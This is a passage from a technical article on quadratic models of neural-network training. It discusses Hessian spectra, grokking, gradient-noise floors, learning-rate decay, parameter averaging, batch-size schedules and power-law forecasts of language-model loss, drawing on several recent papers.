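The negative eigenvalue also explains a long delay before the network generalises. The initial component along the hard direction is about 1/√d, and each step multiplies it by roughly 1 + η|λ|, so it takes a number of steps proportional to log d to become noticeable. In a run with 5,000 dimensions and 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell early while the test loss barely changed. Much later, the network learned the hidden direction and the gap between the two losses closed, a pattern known as grokking. The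 result about the spectrum is proved, but its connection to these later steps rests on a heuristic argument and simulations.

### Spikes without any signal

A new outlier does not prove that a network has learned something useful. Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, trained two-layer networks on targets that depend on a few input directions, using a new example at every step. They then examined the part of the first-layer weights in the other directions, which contain no information about the target.

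After 2,000 steps with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the matrix of inner products between the units' weight vectors in these irrelevant directions had a top eigenvalue of 63.3, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over five runs. At the start of training, the bulk of the eigenvalues ended at 4. The spike made up about 5.5% of the trace, and halving the dimension roughly halved its size. Its share of the trace therefore stays about constant as the dimension grows. A deterministic limit is hardest to prove for growing spikes of this kind.

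SGD creates the spike because a single example updates all the hidden units at once. Each unit moves along the irrelevant part of that example, which is random, by an amount that depends on the prediction error and the unit's output weight. These amounts follow a systematic pattern across the units, and this pattern accumulates over training even though the random direction changes at each step.

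The matrix is the covariance of the hidden units' inputs due to the irrelevant directions. Although it is not the loss Hessian, it can affect the curvature for the output layer. It can also hurt generalisation, because the random input can then move many hidden units together, which adds variance to the prediction. In simulations, freezing the directions of the irrelevant weights lowered the test error, but it also stopped those weights from growing, so Demir and Doğan could not attribute the whole improvement to removing the spikes. Their simulations of the spike and of freezing used ReLU units, whereas the theorems require smooth activation functions.

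### Whether late training needs any of this

There is good evidence that these effects matter mostly early in training, and that a quadratic fitted to a later checkpoint can ignore them. In Meterez and colleagues' language models, the spectra changed little over the second half of training, and local quadratics often predicted the loss well near the end. In Agarwala and Pennington's ResNet-18 runs, the trace of the kernel matrix rose only slowly for most of training, and the late fall in K came mainly from the step-size schedule.

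But the curvature may change slowly either because the network has nearly finished learning or because instability is keeping the curvature from rising. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) distinguishes these cases by raising the stability threshold partway through training, for example by reducing momentum. With small batches, batch sharpness started rising again towards a higher plateau, even when it had already levelled off. With intermediate batches, the network had effectively converged by then, and the change had little effect.

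A fixed quadratic is a reasonable model if the network has nearly converged. If instability is holding the curvature in place, a quadratic measured at the plateau has the right spectrum but lacks the feedback that keeps the curvature there. It may therefore diverge when the network does not, and it cannot predict how the spectrum would change with a different step size. This fits the failure of Meterez and colleagues' quadratics at a constant step size.

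Late feature learning is a harder case because the loss can look settled while the parameters slowly move along a direction of negative curvature. A quadratic with the full Hessian would include that direction, but the Gauss–Newton quadratic would not capture the escape along it. A stable spectrum is therefore good evidence that the quadratic approximation is accurate over a short window with a decaying step size, but much weaker evidence that the network has stopped learning features.

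## Using the model to choose batch size and learning-rate schedule

Practitioners rarely measure a Hessian before choosing a batch size or a learning-rate schedule, which is the rule for changing the step size during training. They can plan a run using a quadratic model whose spectrum they assume or fit to earlier runs. Such a model leaves out changes in curvature, so only trials can show whether choices based on it work well.

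### Removing error without leaving noise

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, studied this choice with the noisy quadratic model, in which the gradient noise has a fixed covariance. If c is the noise variance of one example along an eigenvector, the expected loss in that mode after t steps is

ℓ(t) = (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ ℓ(0) + [1 − (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ] · ηc / (2B(2 − ηλ)).

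The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the second rises towards a noise floor. A larger step removes error in low-curvature modes faster but raises the floor, so it makes sense to take large steps for most of the run and reduce the noise near the end.

The next table applies this to the running example, with sampling noise, a batch size of one, label noise of variance 1 and an initial error of 1 in every mode. It shows the loss above the minimum after 150,000 steps.

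| Schedule | Spikes | Bulk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant η = 0.0001 | 1.5 | 57.9 | 59.4 |
| Constant η = 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| η = 0.001, falling linearly to zero over the last 10% | under 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Constant η = 0.001, averaging the last 50,000 parameter vectors | under 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

With the small step, most of the loss is in the bulk. Decaying the learning rate late in training removes nearly all the noise along the spikes, which respond within tens of steps, but little of the noise in the bulk, which responds too slowly. Averaging the parameters has a similar effect because random displacements in opposite directions cancel. With a batch of 20, the noise at a constant η = 0.001 would add only about 0.013 to the loss, so neither method would have much noise to remove.

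Zhang and colleagues used the same reasoning to compare optimisers. Like momentum, preconditioning speeds up the slow modes but raises the noise floor, so it should help more with large batches. As the model predicted, their network experiments showed that Adam and K-FAC, which rescales gradients using an estimate of curvature, kept benefiting from larger batches well past the size at which SGD with momentum stopped benefiting.

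### Testing whether decay is necessary

*Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice about decay on language models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. The usual cosine schedule requires a developer to fix the length of the run in advance, so the paper examined whether a single run with averaged parameters could match cosine schedules tuned separately for each length.

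One candidate kept the step size constant after warm-up, and the other reduced it roughly as 1/√t. Both used a moving average whose half-life was about 4% of the training so far. The smaller model trained for up to 32 times the standard budget of about 20 tokens per parameter, and the larger for up to 16 times.

To imitate a developer who does not know when training will end, they chose the settings that were best at four times the standard budget and left them unchanged. For the smaller model, the loss was at most 0.0051 higher than that of the tuned cosine runs with a constant step size, and at most 0.0041 higher with a 1/√t schedule. For the larger model, both schedules beat cosine at every length tested from four times the standard budget onward.

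They then raised the smaller model's batch size from 256 to 4,096 sequences, where the quadratic predicts that learning-rate decay matters less. The constant schedule was generally better than cosine for all runs longer than the standard budget. The 1/√t schedule also beat cosine but did worse than the constant one, as expected if decay was unnecessary.

This supports the prediction about noise, but the cosine runs differed from the others in more than their schedule, since they used their final parameters without averaging. The comparison between the constant and 1/√t schedules is cleaner because both used averaging. Neither comparison tests for a particular spectrum, because any model in which larger batches reduce noise would lead to a similar prediction.

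### A power law instead of spikes and a bulk

To predict the loss itself, recent models replace the two groups of eigenvalues with power laws: n^(−α) for the n-th eigenvalue and n^(−β) for its share of the initial loss, with β > 1. Let T be the sum of the step sizes so far, which theorists call intrinsic time. Modes with eigenvalues well above 1/T have decayed, and the others have barely changed. About T^(1/α) modes have therefore decayed, and the loss in the rest is proportional to

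T^(−(β − 1)/α).

The table compares the running example with a spectrum of 50/n and β = 1.5, using η = 0.001 and no noise.

| Steps | Loss remaining, spikes and bulk | Loss remaining, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 65% |
| 100 | 49% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.002% | 0.7% |

The running example again shows a fast drop followed by a slow phase. Under the power law, after an initial period, each tenfold increase in steps cuts the loss by the same factor, which is closer to the steady improvement developers see in language models. The power law also gives model size a role, since a larger model can learn modes further down the spectrum.

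The exponents also determine the schedule. For linear regression with averaging, Meterez and colleagues proved that a step size proportional to t^(−γ), with γ = 1 − α/β, gives the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when 1 < α < β ≤ 2α. If β is between 1 and α, earlier work shows that a constant step size is enough. A larger β puts more of the loss in modes that decay early, so reducing noise matters sooner.

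### Forecasting the loss of larger models

Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, turned the power-law quadratic into a forecasting tool. A network with N parameters can learn only the first N modes of an infinite quadratic. After K steps with batch size B, the predicted loss is

L = L₀ + Σₙ₍ₙ>N₎ P/n^β + Σₙ₍ₙ≤N₎ (P/n^β)(1 − ηλₙ)²ᴷ + noise term.

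L₀ is the loss that no model can remove. The first sum is the loss in modes the network cannot fit, and the second is the initial error that training has not yet removed. The noise term is proportional to 1/B, and its variance along successive eigenvectors follows a separate power law. The model has seven parameters, plus an eighth for layer normalisation, which reduces the effective step size as the weights grow and matters mainly for small batches.

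They fitted the model to small language-model runs and predicted the losses of runs with up to 1,024 times as much compute and up to 2 billion parameters. They compared its predictions with those of the Chinchilla formula, which adds a power law in model size to one in the number of training tokens. The error measure they report corresponds to these average percentage errors.

| Runs | Noisy quadratic system | Chinchilla formula |
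|---|---|---|
| Small runs used for fitting | 3% | 1% |
| Larger runs with varied model size | 2.5% | 9% |
| Larger runs with varied batch size | 6% | 10% |

The Chinchilla formula fitted the small runs better than the quadratic model did but extrapolated worse. The comparison in the last row is less fair because the Chinchilla formula doesn't include batch size. On a second dataset, with only a sixfold increase in compute, the quadratic model's advantage was much smaller.

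Li and Maddison also used the fitted model to choose network size, batch size and number of steps under a limit on compute and a second limit on time, memory or data. The configurations they chose this way were close to the best ones found by training. But changes in the initial step size affected the model's predictions more than they affected real networks, so the model is not yet a reliable way to choose the step size.

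### Scheduling batch size and step size together

Wang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training*, extended the Volterra equation to runs in which both the batch size and the step size change. Intrinsic time measures progress on the initial error, while the ratio r = B/η determines how much noise SGD adds per unit of that time. For a fixed number of examples, the best ratio at time u in a run ending at T is

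r(u) ∝ √(k(T − u) · (F(u) + σ²)),

where k is the share of the noise that survives until the end, F is the loss still to be learned and σ² is the label-noise variance. Late in training, F + σ² is almost constant but new noise has little time to fade, so the ratio should rise. One can raise it by reducing the step size or by enlarging the batch.

Three experiments with plain SGD tested parts of this theory. In the first, eleven copies of a 30-million-parameter language model continued training from one checkpoint to the same intrinsic time. Schedules that raised B/η faster reached a lower loss, though with diminishing gains. They also used more compute, because it takes more steps to cover the same intrinsic time when the steps are smaller. The fastest decay required about 80 times as many steps and tokens as the constant schedule.

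The second experiment compared two training runs of a 300-million-parameter model, with the same data and the same path of B/η. One run had a batch of 16 and a falling step size, and the other had a constant step size and a growing batch. Their losses nearly coincided when plotted against intrinsic time. With Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix, the curves matched when the researchers used B/η² instead. They found this ratio by calibration rather than from the theory.

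In the third, they fitted a seven-parameter version of the Volterra equation to a run whose step size dropped in two stages late in training. The fitted equation then predicted the loss, without refitting, under a schedule that decayed smoothly over the last fifth of training. This is a useful test, but both schedules used the same constant step size for the first 80% of training.

### Why a good forecast does not confirm the spectrum

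Very different spectra can produce the same loss curve. Suppose the eigenvalues are e^(−n) instead of a power law, and mode n starts with a loss proportional to e^(−n/2). By intrinsic time T, about log T modes have decayed, and the remaining loss is proportional to e^(−(log T)/2) = T^(−1/2). The table above shows the same exponent for a spectrum of 50/n. A developer could forecast the loss well with either spectrum if the fitted range was long enough and the noise was small.

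The fitted values show that this problem arises in practice. For plain SGD on web text, Li and Maddison obtained an eigenvalue exponent of 0.70, whereas the fits of Wang and colleagues imply about 1. Both could be right, since the models and schedules differed, but Wang and colleagues caution that their fit does not identify the long-run exponent for noise.

The fitted source exponents are above 1, while *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* measured values below 1 at trained checkpoints. Li and Maddison could not have found a value below 1, because their formula requires β > 1 to keep the loss finite. Their fit also implies a noise variance proportional to about λ^2.5 for Adam and λ^3.3 for SGD, outside the range of λ to λ² that the 2026 theory of Zhang and colleagues gives for late training. The fitted parameters may therefore compensate for effects that the model omits, such as changing features.

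Changing the updates in selected directions is a more direct test of the mechanism. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) increased the batch size of a language-model run sixteenfold, from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, and the step size fourfold. This left the loss higher than in a run that kept the small batch. They then repeated the switch but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. Over the next 8% of training, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the gap in loss. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%.

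This agrees with their analysis of a noisy quadratic. For an optimiser that uses only the sign of each momentum entry, the best step size grows roughly as √B in directions where noise is large relative to curvature, and almost in proportion to B where curvature dominates, so no single rule suits every direction. The experiment also shows that a few steep directions can still matter even when a smooth power law predicts the total loss well.

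### When the noise is not bounded

The noisy quadratic system assumes that the gradient noise has the same covariance throughout training. Many general convergence proofs make the weaker assumption that its variance stays below some constant. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, published evidence against bounded noise in October. They moved the parameters of untrained language models in random directions and measured the gradient variance at 50 distances from the starting point. It grew roughly as

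G² + b²·(distance)^a,

where G and b are fitted constants. The exponent a was 0.98 for a model with 100 million parameters, 1.38 for 600 million and 1.49 for 1 billion.

These measurements do not come from training runs. Training moves the parameters in directions that lower the loss, and in linear regression this reduces the minibatch noise even as the parameters move away from their starting point. The results rule out constant noise as a general description of these networks, but they do not show that noise grows during training.

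Fazla and colleagues also built a scheduler that enlarges the batch as the parameters move away from initialisation. On the largest model, it reached a loss of 2.633, compared with 2.685 for a small fixed batch and 2.670 for a large one, and took about 5% as many steps as the small batch. They tuned the step size only for the small batch and rescaled it for the others, so the large batch may have been at a disadvantage. Larger batches late in training are also better under the quadratic model, but for a different reason, so we can't tell from this result which account of the noise is correct.

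### What to calculate and what to try

A quadratic can help with these decisions:

- **Whether to decay the step size or average the parameters.** Both are worth more when minibatch noise accounts for much of the remaining loss.
- **Whether to reduce the step size or enlarge the batch under plain SGD.** Schedules with the same path of B/η should give similar losses at the same intrinsic time.
- **How to divide compute between model size, batch size and steps.** This requires fitting the model to smaller runs with the same optimiser and type of schedule.

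These decisions need a direct trial:

- **The peak step size.** Fitted quadratics exaggerate its effect, and the stability limit depends on curvature that training changes.
- **How to rescale the step size for a new batch size.** Dang and colleagues tried 216 rules for a language model and 648 for an image classifier, using Muon for most weights and Adam for the rest. The best rule differed between the two tasks.
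- **Which optimiser to use.** In their language-model tests, SOAP was best with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens but fell to third at 2 million, behind Shampoo, even though they tuned every optimiser separately at each batch size.
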